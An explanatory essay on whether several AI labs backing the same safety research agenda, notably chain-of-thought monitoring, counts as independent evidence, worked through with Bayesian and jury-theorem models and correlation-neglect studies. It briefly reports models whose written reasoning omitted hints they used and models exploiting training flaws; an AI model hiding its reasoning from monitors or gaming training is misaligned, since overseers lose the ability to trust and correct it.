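# Agreement between AI labs on safety research agendas, and how far it counts as independent confirmation

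## When several AI labs choose the same safety agenda

AI safety research is technical work meant to keep advanced AI systems from causing large unintended harm. Much of it happens inside frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable general AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. A research agenda here means a line of research to which a lab commits people and computing power over months or years. When several labs take up the same agenda, observers often treat the agreement as evidence that the agenda is good. The strength of that evidence depends on how the labs came to agree.

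Press coverage of one position paper illustrates this reasoning. On 15 July 2025, as Crouse (2025) reported in *Monitor AI's Decision-Making Black Box*, researchers from the three labs and several other institutions released a paper on chain-of-thought monitoring, which means reading the reasoning a model writes out before it answers and checking it for signs of misbehaviour. Much of the coverage focused on who had signed. VentureBeat opened with scientists who had "abandoned their fierce corporate rivalry" and said the cooperation "signals the gravity with which the industry views this issue". The headline of Nolan's (2025) Fortune article, which begins *Researchers from top AI labs including Google, OpenAI, and Anthropic warn*, put the company names before the warning. The website FirstPrinciples came closest to stating the inference outright when it wrote that so many leaders uniting behind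 one technical proposal "is, in itself, a statement".

A safety agenda backed by several labs is much more likely to be sound than one backed by a single lab, if each lab judged it for itself. The labs all know the technology and compete with each other, but competition is weak evidence that they judged independently. Two companies can compete for customers while hiring from the same pool of people and reading the same papers.

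It is hard to treat the July 2025 paper as independent confirmation. VentureBeat quoted Bowen Baker, the OpenAI researcher who led it, as writing that people at many institutions had collaborated and "came to consensus around this important direction". People who reach a consensus by talking to each other have given one joint verdict, so counting it once for each employer overcounts it. The signatories were also individuals, and though some were senior, an Anthropic employee's signature does not commit Anthropic's budget. Labs separately putting staff on the same line of work would be stronger evidence, but that is harder to observe.

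### What an outsider can see

Outsiders rarely see the discussions in which a lab chooses its agenda, so they rely on indirect evidence from papers, hires, newly formed or disbanded teams, and published safety policies.

Counts of published papers are easy to misread. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a nonprofit's graded comparison of nine AI companies, lists 46 papers from Anthropic, 40 from Google DeepMind and 28 from OpenAI between 2023 and May 2026 that could plausibly help avert large-scale harm. Anthropic's yearly count rose from 7 in 2023 to 20 in 2025. For *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, Finke collected 59 posts from OpenAI's blog, 86 from Anthropic's and 233 papers from DeepMind's index, had a language model sort them by title, and found that the safety share at Anthropic was falling. The two findings need not conflict, because a count can rise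 while a share falls. But one commenter pointed out that Finke had probably missed posts on Anthropic's separate alignment blog. Another noted that labs publish little of their research on frontier language models, so public output cannot show what fraction of that effort goes to safety.

A lab's teams can reveal priorities that don't show up in its papers. OpenAI's list of teams for the Future of Life Institute includes groups for mechanistic interpretability (working out what computations happen inside a model), for chain-of-thought interpretability and for automating alignment research. A missing team can also be informative. Arb Research, a research consultancy, noted in its *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025* that OpenAI had no named successor to Superalignment, its former team for controlling AI systems much smarter than people, and entered "None" under the company's public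 alignment agenda. The review is rough. Its compilers spent about two hours on each entry, and a reader found invented titles in one section.

The same review quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, saying of his researchers that "they're going to work on what they're going to work on". If that is even partly true, a lab's agenda may sometimes be just the sum of what its staff wanted to do, and its leaders may not have weighed it against alternatives.

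### Decisions, results and motives

A lab's decision to fund a safety agenda is a forecast that the work will be useful, whereas an experimental result is something other people can check and repeat. Statements like "OpenAI and Anthropic support chain-of-thought monitoring" often cover both, but the two deserve different weight.

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) introduced tests of how well a monitor can use a model's reasoning, and studied how the results change with more training and more computing time per question. Such tests can give unfavorable results, and some earlier ones did. Four months before the joint paper, as VentureBeat noted, Anthropic researchers slipped models hints about the correct answer and checked whether their written reasoning mentioned using them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints 25% of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 did so 39% of the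 time.

Anthropic staff endorsed the agenda after their own company had published a discouraging result about it. This was reasonable, since a weakness in a method is a good reason to study it. But it makes the number of backers a poor guide to how the experiments have gone. Three labs that adopt an agenda in the same year have made three forecasts, but they may all have based them on the same experiment.

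A lab's support for an agenda doesn't determine what the lab does next. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* reports an audit in which none of the three labs disclosed all four indicators that would let outsiders track whether monitoring still works.

Even labs that choose an agenda carefully can do so for different reasons. Managers may think that it will reduce the risk from advanced AI, or only that it is feasible, because their staff can make progress on it with the models and computers they have. Or the work may suit the company because it improves a product, reassures regulators or attracts recruits. Chain-of-thought monitoring plausibly satisfies all of these at once, so it is hard to tell which motive led a lab to choose it. The models already write out their reasoning, so it is easy to collect. Reading it also helps developers find bugs in their tests and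 catch models that exploit flaws in training, which a company would want even if it had no interest in catastrophic risk.

Outside judges have been less convinced that these methods reduce risk. According to the Future of Life Institute, members of the seven-person panel behind the *AI Safety Index* questioned both interpretability and chain-of-thought monitoring because "detection is not prevention". The labs' agreement is probably better evidence of feasibility than of risk reduction. Labs find out within months whether their researchers can make progress with a method, but none has yet been able to observe whether it will keep working on much more capable systems.

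### How far the labs' agendas coincide

The labs match most closely in their safety policies. AISafety.info's *All the labs AI safety plans* (2025) compares Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, and concludes that all three have similar "bones". In each policy, the company promises to test its models for dangerous capabilities during development and to add safeguards if it finds them. All three cover biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI systems that can do AI research on their own, although Anthropic's 2025 text treated cyberattacks more tentatively than the others. The terms differ ("Capability Thresholds" at Anthropic, "Critical Capability Levels" at DeepMind), and it is not always clear whether they mean the same thing.

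That similarity can be explained largely without three separate judgements. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, companies began publishing such policies in September 2023, and sixteen promised to do so at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Twelve had published one by December 2025. Companies that have promised to write the same kind of document will write similar documents, whatever each privately thinks of the approach. Their leaders also seem to hold different views. AISafety.info reports that Dario Amodei of Anthropic put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25%, while Altman put his own estimate of catastrophe at 2% in October 2025. The two figures may rest on different definitions, but the similar policies are hard to read as a shared view of how well such policies work.

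The labs have also loosened their safety commitments in similar ways. Anthropic's 2023 policy included a commitment to pause if its safety procedures fell behind its models. The 2026 version makes delay depend on whether the company believes it has a significant lead over competitors. OpenAI's 2025 framework lets the company adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The Future of Life Institute found that the wording of DeepMind's policy changed from "would put on hold" in the first version to "may" in the second, and that the third contained no such commitment.

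Axios (2026) covered these changes under the headline *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, treating them as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding rather than as three expert judgments against pausing. That reading is sensible, because competition pushes every lab the same way. But to be consistent, a reader who sees commercial pressure behind a shared retreat also has to look for it behind a shared research agenda, even if they welcome the agreement.

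In research itself, the overlap is wide but looser. The Future of Life Institute lists the same subjects for the mentoring that all three labs offer through MATS, a training programme for new safety researchers: AI control (getting useful work out of a model that might be hostile), scalable oversight (supervising AI on tasks that people cannot check unaided), model organisms (models that researchers deliberately make misbehave), model internals, model welfare and security. The wording may be identical partly because of how the compilers summarised the programmes. Anthropic and OpenAI run one of the mentoring streams jointly. Arb Research's entry on chain-of-thought monitoring also lists researchers from more than one lab, including Baker and Leo Gao of OpenAI and Rohin Shah and Erik Jenner of DeepMind.

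The agendas that several labs favour also change over time. *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment and safety*, an earlier edition of the same review, said the big labs seemed to be "betting the farm on scalable oversight". By 2025 the review had dozens of entries, and that description no longer fitted the labs' work. The overlap found between labs also depends on how broad the categories are. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) sorted 80 papers into nine approaches, and with so few categories some overlap between companies is almost guaranteed.

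The table shows where the labs stood in mid-2026. Most of the entries come from the Future of Life Institute, but the one on OpenAI's missing agenda comes from Arb Research and dates from the end of 2025.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public research plan | Six long-term themes set out in 2023, including interpretability and scalable oversight | General safety principles, but no public alignment agenda | Detailed technical paper of April 2025 on misuse and misalignment |
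| Interpretability | Chief executive's goal: tools that "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027 | Dedicated team for mechanistic interpretability | Shift in December 2025 from full reverse-engineering to "pragmatic" work on practical tasks |
| Monitoring of models used inside the company | Plan to log all critical AI-development activity and have AI analyse the logs | AI monitor that reads the reasoning and actions of internal coding agents | Chain-of-thought monitoring as a possible safeguard for high-risk uses |
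| Current safety policy | Version 3.2, April 2026 | Version 2, April 2025 | Version 3.1, April 2026 |

The labs disagree most sharply in the interpretability row. All three work on interpretability, but in 2025 Amodei wrote of a race to understand models before they become too powerful, while DeepMind's team announced that it was giving up on fully reverse-engineering networks. Counting three labs in favour of interpretability merges two positions that conflict on what the research can achieve. Broader labels make agreement easier to find, but that agreement is less informative about any particular programme.

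### Who relies on the agreement

Students and early-career researchers are probably the most susceptible to the labs' influence. Arb Research compiled its review partly to orient newcomers, and someone choosing a thesis topic will notice which agendas are associated with well-known lab employees. Funders are tempted to follow the labs too when they cannot judge a technical proposal themselves, and academics may do so because the labs offer collaborators and jobs. Labs also help fund outside research. OpenAI has committed $7.5 million to the Alignment Project, a fund for independent alignment research that the UK's AI Security Institute created.

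Governments hear from several labs at once. Singapore AISI's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) lists among its participants Katherine Lee of OpenAI, Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind and Matthew Jagielski of Anthropic, along with staff of the UK's AI Security Institute, the EU AI Office and Korea's AI Safety Institute. An official who sees the three companies agree may assume that the question has been checked three times. If it has been checked only once, public money and outside talent go to the same agenda the labs have already chosen, and fewer people are able to notice if that agenda is a bad one.

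Agreement among three labs would count as three checks if their judgments were independent. Suppose two doctors agree on a diagnosis. If each examined the patient and ordered separate tests, the second opinion adds a great deal. If both relied on the same blood test and the laboratory mixed up the samples, they will both be wrong. Sources give independent confirmation when their errors are unrelated. More strictly, once you know whether the claim is true, knowing one source's verdict doesn't help you predict the other's. Labs that agree because each has found out for itself that an agenda works meet this standard, however often they agree.

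Agreement between labs does not count as independent confirmation when a common cause pushes them to the same choice whether or not it is right. The Seoul promise is such a cause for their safety policies. For chain-of-thought monitoring, the common cause is the models themselves. OpenAI previewed o1, the first of the reasoning models, in September 2024, and competitors followed soon after, as Nolan recounts. Several labs then had systems that wrote out their thinking in readable language, and each had reason to study the transcripts, whether or not monitoring them will still work on later models.

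## How much agreement proves when the sources are connected

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief given new evidence, can measure how strongly several labs' agreement supports an agenda. The rule is easiest to use with odds. Someone who thinks an agenda has a 30% chance of being good puts the odds at 3 to 7. They then multiply those odds by the new evidence's likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the agenda is good than if it is bad.

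Suppose a lab adopts a good agenda with probability 0.6 and a bad one with probability 0.3. These figures are illustrative, since nobody has measured how often labs back agendas that turn out well. One adoption then has a likelihood ratio of 0.6 / 0.3 = 2, so it doubles the odds that the agenda is good from 3:7 to 6:7, raising the probability from 30% to 46%.

With three labs, the answer depends on how their choices are related. The simplest assumption is conditional independence, meaning that once we know whether an agenda is good or bad, one lab's choice tells us nothing more about another's. All three labs then adopt a good agenda with probability 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.216 and a bad one with probability 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.027. The likelihood ratios of independent sources multiply, so the three adoptions have a combined ratio of 2 × 2 × 2 = 8, which raises the probability that the agenda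 is good from 30% to 77%.

Even independent labs provide little evidence if they are poor judges. If they adopted bad agendas with probability 0.5 instead of 0.3, each adoption would have a ratio of 1.2, and three independent adoptions would have a combined ratio of about 1.7, less than that of a single adoption in the first example. If labs were equally likely to adopt good and bad agendas, agreement among any number of them would be no evidence that an agenda was good.

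### Labs that follow a shared source

Conditional independence fails when labs take their verdicts from the same source, such as an influential researcher or a widely read paper. Voting researchers have a simple model of this, in which a leader forms an opinion but doesn't vote. Each voter copies the leader with probability π and otherwise votes on their own judgement. According to *Bridging Dependence* (Karge, 2026), Boland, Proschan and Tong introduced this opinion-leader model in 1989, and Berg extended it in 1994 to votes with unequal weights.

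For labs, π is the probability that a lab follows the shared source's verdict instead of judging for itself. Suppose that π = 0.7 and that the source is exactly as good a judge as the labs, so it favours a good agenda with probability 0.6 and a bad one with probability 0.3.

If the source favours a good agenda, each lab adopts it with probability 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.88, because the lab either copies the source or reaches the same view alone. All three then adopt it with probability 0.88³, or about 0.68. If the source rejects the agenda, a lab adopts it only if it ignores the source and favours the agenda on its own judgment, with probability 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18. All three do so less than 1% of the time. Weighting the two cases by their probabilities (60% and 40%) gives a 0.411 probability that all three labs adopt a good agenda. The same steps give 0.148 for a bad agenda. The likelihood ratio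 is therefore 0.411 / 0.148, or about 2.8, which raises the probability that the agenda is good from 30% to only 54%.

Labs that follow a shared source are more likely to all adopt an agenda, whether or not it is good, but the proportional increase is larger for bad agendas. At π = 0.7, three labs all adopt a good agenda about twice as often as independent labs would, and a bad one more than five times as often.

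| Following probability (π) | Likelihood ratio of three adoptions | Probability that the agenda is good, starting from 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 8 | 77% |
| 0.3 | 5.5 | 70% |
| 0.5 | 3.8 | 62% |
| 0.7 | 2.8 | 54% |
| 0.9 | 2.2 | 49% |
| 1 (pure copying) | 2 | 46% |

The bottom row is the same as for a single adoption because, if all three labs always copy the source, an observer learns only the source's opinion. At π = 0.7, the second and third labs add a little evidence, raising the ratio from 2 with one adoption to about 2.5 with two and 2.8 with three.

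Adoption by most of a group of independent labs can be stronger evidence for an agenda than adoption by every lab in a connected group. In the example, a lab declines a good agenda with probability 0.4 and a bad one with probability 0.7, so a refusal has a likelihood ratio of about 0.57. If two of three independent labs adopt an agenda and the third declines it, the combined ratio is 2 × 2 × 0.57, or about 2.3. That is slightly more than the 2.2 from three labs that all adopt it but follow a shared source 90% of the time.

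The table's ratios also hold only if each lab decides separately when to follow the source. Labs may defer on the same occasions, for example on questions that none of them can yet test. If all three labs follow the source 70% of the time, and always at the same times, the ratio falls from 2.8 to 2.2. An average π taken over many decisions would then make the labs look more independent than they are on such questions.

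### Correlation and the effective number of sources

Statisticians more often describe dependence by a correlation coefficient, ρ, which is 0 for unrelated verdicts and 1 for verdicts that always match. Karge shows that in the opinion-leader model the correlation between any two voters is π², provided that the leader and the voters are equally reliable. Two voters' verdicts are related only when both follow the leader, because otherwise at least one is using private judgement. Each follows with probability π, so both follow with probability π². If labs follow a shared source 70% of the time, the correlation between any two of them is therefore 0.49.

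The result also assumes that the correlation is measured with the truth held fixed. Two competent labs will tend to agree because both are often right, and that agreement doesn't count against them. The labs' private judgements must be independent of each other and of the leader's, and each lab must decide separately whether to follow the leader. If all the labs follow on the same occasions, the correlation is π instead of π², or 0.7 instead of 0.49.

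When the leader is more or less reliable than the voters, the formula becomes

ρ = π² p̂(1 − p̂) / μ(1 − μ), where μ = πp̂ + (1 − π)p.

Here p̂ is the probability that the leader is right, p is the probability that a voter judging alone is right, and μ is the probability that a voter is right after any copying. Karge finds that if the voters also differ in reliability, no single correlation describes the whole group, because each pair of voters has its own.

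Correlation can be converted into an effective number of sources, which is the number of independent sources that would carry the same information as the connected ones. Imagine that n sources each estimate some quantity, that their errors all have the same variance, and that every pair of errors has correlation ρ. The average of n independent estimates has a variance equal to that of one estimate divided by n. With correlated errors, the variance of the average is larger by a factor of 1 + (n − 1)ρ. The connected sources are therefore only as precise as

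n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Three labs with π = 0.7 have an effective number of 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.49), or about 1.5. With π = 0.3 the figure is about 2.5, and with π = 0.9 it is 1.1.

The idea goes back to *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985), which concentrated on sources whose errors follow a joint normal distribution. The paper found that the upper limits on what dependent sources can provide "tend to be remarkably low". This is because the effective number of independent sources approaches 1/ρ as the number of sources grows, but never exceeds it, where ρ is the correlation between their errors. At a correlation of 0.49, an unlimited number of sources would be worth about two independent ones.

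A formula for averaging numerical estimates may not suit a yes-or-no choice like adopting an agenda, but it is approximately right for three labs. In the running example, each independent adoption doubles the odds, so 1.5 independent adoptions should multiply them by 2 to the power of 1.5, or about 2.8, the same figure as in the opinion-leader calculation.

The two methods diverge when there are many labs, because the ceiling of 1/ρ doesn't apply strictly to unanimous choices. When every lab adopts an agenda, each additional adoption still adds a little evidence, since labs that judged for themselves would sometimes have refused. At π = 0.7, each further adoption eventually multiplies the ratio by about 1.1. Ten unanimous adoptions give a ratio of 5.9, still less than the 8 from three independent labs.

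### What the jury theorems add

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet considered a group choosing between two options by majority vote. If the members vote independently and each is right with the same probability above one half, the majority's chance of being right rises toward certainty as the group grows. When each voter is right 60% of the time, a majority of three is right 65% of the time and a majority of 101 about 98% of the time. Later work on opinion leaders complicated this result.

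A common influence can destroy this effect. Suppose again that voters are right 60% of the time, but each now copies an equally competent leader with probability 0.7. When the leader is wrong, only 18% of the votes in a large group will be correct, so the majority is wrong too. The majority is therefore right 60% of the time, as often as the leader alone. With these numbers, a condition Karge gives for large groups requires the probability of copying to be below one in six. Above that level, the voters who judge for themselves can't outvote a mistaken leader.

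Ladha showed in 1992 that Condorcet's conclusion can survive some dependence if the average correlation between voters is low enough. Arrhenius and Markström (2024), in *More, better or different*, state his result as a guaranteed minimum for the probability that the majority is right. This minimum is d² / (σ² + d²), where d is the margin by which the expected number of correct votes exceeds half, and σ² is the variance of that number. Positive correlations increase the variance and so weaken the guarantee. Negative correlations reduce it, so sources whose mistakes tend to offset each other give a stronger guarantee than independent ones. The true probability can be well above the minimum, because Ladha's formula uses only the correlations between pairs. If all n voters are equally competent and every pair has the same correlation ρ, the size of the group affects the guarantee only through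 the effective number, n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

All these theorems require voters who are better than chance. In *On the Probability of the Condorcet Jury Theorem*, Romaniega Sancho (2021) starts with no evidence about competence in either direction and finds that, under his assumptions, the theorem's conclusion almost surely fails, even for independent voters. Anyone who cites agreement among several labs as evidence therefore needs some reason to think that labs are good at choosing agendas. Their record in building capable models is weak support for that, since choosing an agenda means predicting what will make future systems safe.

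Romaniega Sancho also describes how to combine the votes of independent voters with unequal skill. Under certain assumptions, the best rule weights each vote by the logarithm of the voter's odds of being right. In his example, two panel members are right 90% of the time and three are right 60% of the time. A simple majority is right 87.7% of the time, which is worse than one expert alone, but giving each expert three times the weight of each other member raises this to 92.7%. The weaker members help by breaking ties when the experts disagree. Similarly, a less experienced lab can add useful evidence if it judges for itself, but it adds little if it mostly copies the lab that everyone already trusts.

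### Shared errors without contact

Agreement between labs can lose value as evidence even if the labs never talk to or watch each other. Three such labs may still test a monitoring method on the same flawed benchmark, much as the two doctors relied on the same blood test. The calculation for copying still applies if π is now the chance that a lab's verdict depends on the benchmark.

Madsen, Connor Desai and Pilditch note that several sources may have used the same data, had the same training or background, or repeated the same story. Only the last requires a story to pass from one source to another. Two researchers with the same training can overlook the same problem without ever being in contact, and so can labs that work separately on similar reasoning models.

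Contact can also make labs more accurate without making them repeat each other's mistakes. If one lab sends another its raw data and the second finds a bug, both benefit. Arrhenius and Markström give the example of a committee planning a railway bridge, where the engineer can discard unworkable designs because the geologist has explained the ground. In their model, a committee with a fixed total working time does better than one person only if its members learn fast enough from being in the group. A rule forbidding labs to talk to each other would prevent some of the errors they pass on, but it would also prevent many of the corrections and would not fix a flawed benchmark.

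Outsiders who want to know how independent the labs are should therefore look for anything that could make all of them wrong at once. Meetings, joint papers and shared staff are only indirect evidence of such causes. Agreement can also come from commercial incentives or from later labs copying earlier ones, and these cases need somewhat different calculations.

An observer who sees only that sources agree can't tell whether they are all right or all wrong. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (Sasahara, Naito and Fujie, 2026) discusses this problem for people who put one question to several AI models. If the models make similar errors, they can be unanimously wrong more often than they would be if their errors were independent, even though each is reliable on its own and none has malfunctioned. Related work on the "paradox of unanimity" shows that overwhelming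 agreement can become less reassuring if a systematic fault is possible.

Sasahara and colleagues also calculate how often good independent advisers disagree. With twenty advisers who are each right 90% of the time, the majority is almost certain to be correct, yet at least two advisers are on each side in about 61% of cases. If a panel splits much less often than this, its members may be making the same errors. But the questions may also be easy, or the advisers may differ in skill, and both explanations have to be ruled out before concluding that the advisers share errors.

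The same check would be informative if applied to labs. In the running example, three independent labs would disagree about a good agenda 72% of the time. If the real labs hardly ever disagreed, that would suggest a shared source, or agendas whose merit was obvious. An outsider would struggle to run this test because labs seldom publish lists of the agendas they rejected, so an agenda that two labs tried and one turned down is much harder to find than one they all support.

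### How people judge connected sources

People are often bad at making these adjustments. They treat connected sources as if they were independent, a mistake psychologists and economists call correlation neglect. *The Illusion of Consensus* (Yousif, Aboody and Keil, 2019), one of the best-known demonstrations, reports five experiments with 240 American adults in each.

In the first experiment, participants read invented news articles about Japan's economy. One group read four optimistic articles, each citing a different expert, and one pessimistic article. A second group also read four optimistic articles and one pessimistic one, but all four optimistic articles cited the same expert. A third group read only one article on each side. Everyone then rated from 0 to 100 how strongly they agreed that the economy would continue to improve.

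Compared with the group that read only two articles, the group that saw four different experts was 15 points more confident, and the group that saw one expert four times was 13 points more confident. The 2-point difference between them was not statistically significant. Participants could identify the experts afterwards at well above chance, so they had mostly noticed who was cited but didn't use that information when they judged the claim.

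Yousif and colleagues then tried to eliminate the effect. Readers might have assumed that journalists check their experts, so in the second experiment the researchers replaced the articles with student essays about a Swedish tax policy. Four essays with one source still raised confidence by 11 points, compared with 12 for four essays with separate sources. In the third experiment, people were asked to recall the sources before giving their rating. Confidence rose by 11 and 14 points, again not a significant difference, although a further analysis that left out the most extreme ratings suggested that people had discounted the repeated source somewhat.

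Participants in the fourth experiment said which kind of agreement was more believable. Half chose articles with different sources, a third saw no difference, and 16% preferred articles with the same source. Among those who chose different sources, confidence still rose by 14 points with the repeated expert, compared with 20 points with separate experts. This shows that they gave the repeated expert too much weight by their own standard. The 6-point difference was not significant, but the two conditions included only about 80 of these people in total, too few to show that they gave both kinds of agreement equal weight.

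The fifth experiment had a different result. Its articles reported whether students had seen a bear on a school campus. Four articles citing four witnesses raised confidence by 23 points, while four articles citing one witness raised it by 4, which was not significantly different from zero. People understand that repeating one eyewitness's report doesn't create more eyewitnesses, but they find it harder to apply the same idea to expert forecasts. This is a problem for judging research agendas, because a lab's choice of agenda is much more like an economic forecast than an eyewitness report.

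The different results for bears and economists may have another explanation. Four economists may all rely on the same official statistics, even if each is cited in a separate article. Participants may have doubted that the four experts were independent, and so given them less credit than the experimenters expected. If so, part of the supposed error is reasonable caution about the "true" consensus.

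*Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation* (Enke and Zimmermann, 2019) avoided this ambiguity by using computers as sources and telling participants exactly how the information was produced. Participants guessed how many items were in an imaginary container and were paid for accuracy. Four computers, A to D, each produced an unbiased estimate of equal quality. One group saw all four estimates. The other saw A's estimate and three averages, of A and B, A and C, and A and D.

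In one round the four estimates were 12, 9, 10 and 0, so the best guess from this information was their average, 7.75. The second group saw A's estimate of 12 and its average with each of the other three estimates (10.5, 11 and 6). Anyone in that group could recover the original estimates with simple arithmetic. If A says 12 and the average of A and B is 10.5, then B must have said 9. But someone who just averaged the four messages would answer 9.88, because A's high estimate is part of all four.

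Many participants did something like this, even though they had to pass a test on how the messages were produced before starting. Enke and Zimmermann measured the error on a scale where 0 is the rational answer and 1 is complete neglect of the correlation. The median was 0.68 for the group that saw the averages and 0.05 for the group that saw the separate estimates, with 47 people in each. Higher pay made almost no difference, with a median of 0.65. The medians don't show that most people either corrected for the correlation fully or hardly corrected for it at all.

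Participants went wrong mainly because they didn't notice that they were counting A's estimate more than once. When there were only two messages to process, the median error fell to 0. When participants saw both the connected and the unconnected version of the task, the vast majority gave rational answers. Enke and Zimmermann conclude that most people could do the arithmetic but approached the problem in the wrong way. This is encouraging for anyone assessing the labs, but the participants knew exactly which messages contained A's estimate, whereas an outsider has to find out which papers or people influenced each lab.

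People sometimes give connected sources too little weight. Hossain and Okui (2019), in *Belief Formation Under Signal Correlation*, also paid participants to combine related pieces of information. Their participants gave too much weight to moderately and strongly correlated signals but too little to weakly correlated ones. Hossain and Okui show that this pattern can arise if people also believe that each signal is more precise than it is. Similarly, a reader who hears that two labs share a few researchers could dismiss their agreement altogether. But in the table above, agreement among three labs that follow a shared source 30% of the time still has a likelihood ratio of 5.5.

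### When a repeated source deserves more trust

Later experiments on the illusion of consensus have had mixed results. *Limits of repetition in the illusion of consensus* (Connor Desai, Ransom and colleagues, 2025) reviews several of them. Alister and colleagues found a small average preference for independent sources, but only 23% of participants showed it consistently. An earlier study by Connor Desai, Xie and Hayes found a preference when the materials strongly emphasised that the sources were independent. According to RealKM's *Brain power* (2022), participants in that study were more convinced by a true consensus when they understood that pollsters had gathered their evidence separately.

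Connor Desai and colleagues suspected that the earlier experiments had used too few repetitions. They showed people invented social media posts about genetically modified crops, ten on one side and one on the other. The ten posts cited ten different experts for some participants and the same expert for others. Participants rated their confidence after the first two posts and after each further set of three. The ten posts favoured the crops in the first experiment, which analysed data from 132 people, and opposed them in the second, which analysed data from 146.

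After the first set of three, confidence rose by similar amounts in both groups. It then kept rising for those who saw new experts but levelled off for those who saw the same one again. This is good evidence that people can tell the difference, although both experiments used a single topic and the analysis excluded participants who didn't notice that the expert was the same. It is less reassuring about the labs, because three companies backing an agenda is about the number of endorsements at which participants still treated the two kinds of agreement alike.

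In written answers from earlier studies, participants often explained their trust in the repeated expert by saying that someone cited by many others must be especially credible. Yousif and colleagues had raised a similar possibility, that students writing separately might all choose the same source because it was the most persuasive.

The opinion-leader model can represent this if the shared source is a better judge than its followers. If π stays at 0.7 and the labs are unchanged, but the source favours good agendas with probability 0.8 and bad ones with probability 0.2, three adoptions have a likelihood ratio of about 5.5 instead of 2.8 and raise the 30% prior to 70%. The labs' verdicts are still strongly correlated, at about 0.41 for a good agenda. Their agreement is stronger evidence because the source they follow is a better judge, and a discount based only on the correlation would not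 account for that.

When three labs repeat one person's opinion, an observer who already knows that opinion learns much less from their agreement. An observer who doesn't know it can learn something from the labs' choice of whom to follow, but only if the labs can tell a good source from a merely famous one. Philosophers disagree about how much that choice adds.

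## When agreement between connected sources still counts

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, discusses a novice who has to choose between rival experts and is tempted to side with the larger group. He imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. Each follower is exactly as reliable as the guru, because they hold the same opinions, but anyone who already knows the guru's opinion learns nothing from theirs.

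Goldman shows this with Bayes' rule. Suppose one lab (the leader) adopts an agenda and another (the follower) then adopts it too. The likelihood ratio of the two adoptions together is the leader's own ratio multiplied by

P(follower adopts | leader adopts, agenda good) / P(follower adopts | leader adopts, agenda bad).

A blind follower adopts every agenda the leader adopts, good or bad, so both probabilities are 1 and the fraction is 1. In the running example, where a lab adopts a good agenda with probability 0.6 and a bad one with probability 0.3, the follower's agreement leaves the ratio at 2.

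A follower's agreement can add no evidence even if the follower doesn't always agree. Goldman uses the term "non-discriminating reflector" for someone who is just as likely to follow the leader when the leader is wrong as when the leader is right. If the leading lab adopts a good agenda with probability 0.6 and a bad one with probability 0.3, the ratio is 2. If a second lab takes up 80% of the leader's agendas regardless of merit, both labs adopt a good agenda with probability 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 and a bad one with probability 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24, so the ratio is still 2.

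In *Belief Dependence*, Barnett describes a student who rolls a die before each question in a logic exam. He copies his neighbour's answer unless he rolls a six, when he writes the opposite. If she is good at logic, he will usually be right and will sometimes disagree with her, but his answers are worthless to anyone who has seen hers. A lab that adopts a rival's agenda unless it is short of staff is in a similar position. Its refusals make it look independent, but they have nothing to do with whether the agenda is any good.

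The table applies the formula to five kinds of second lab, with a leader whose own adoption has a ratio of 2.

| Second lab | Chance it joins the leader on a good agenda | Chance it joins the leader on a bad agenda | Ratio of both adoptions | Probability that the agenda is good, starting from 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always copies the leader | 1 | 1 | 2 | 46% |
| Follows 80% of the time regardless of merit | 0.8 | 0.8 | 2 | 46% |
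| Copies 70% of the time, otherwise judges for itself | 0.88 | 0.79 | 2.2 | 49% |
| Checks the leader's agendas and rejects half of the bad ones | 1 | 0.5 | 4 | 63% |
| Judges independently | 0.6 | 0.3 | 4 | 63% |

A lab that gets every agenda from the leader, but checks each one before adopting it, can provide as much evidence as an independent lab. The strength of that evidence depends on how much more likely the lab is to reject the leader's bad agendas than the good ones.

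Goldman describes two ways a second expert can meet this standard. The expert can reach the conclusion by a separate route, such as a different experiment, or can listen to the first expert's reasons, think of objections that person missed, and agree only after answering them. Goldman doesn't think a novice should assume by default that either has happened, because people in the same field are so often influenced by the same third parties.

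### Choosing whom to follow

The philosopher David Coady objects that followers may be good at choosing whom to follow. In *When experts disagree* (2007), he argues that Goldman's principle is not true in general and gives a qualified defence of siding with the larger group. Alexandra (2014), reviewing Coady's later book *What to Believe Now*, explains the idea of "meta-expertise", the ability to tell who knows a subject. For example, many climate scientists may rely on a few colleagues for a particular result, but they know which colleagues to rely on, so their agreement should still carry weight with a layperson.

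Suppose an outsider can't tell whether a leading lab is a competent judge or merely famous, and thinks the two equally likely. A competent leader would adopt good agendas with probability 0.8 and bad ones with probability 0.2, while a merely famous one would adopt either with probability 0.5. The leader is then 0.65 / 0.35, or about 1.9, times as likely to adopt an agenda if it is good as if it is bad. If another lab follows only competent leaders, its adoption of the same agenda shows that the leader is competent, and the ratio rises to 4. More followers can't raise it further. For an outsider who already knew that the leader was competent, the ratio would be 4 from the start, and the followers would add no evidence.

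Coady's argument undermines the claim that a follower's agreement is never evidence, but it doesn't undermine Goldman's inequality. Competent leaders are right more often, so a lab that follows only competent leaders is more likely to join a leader's agenda when that agenda is good than when it is bad, as the inequality requires.

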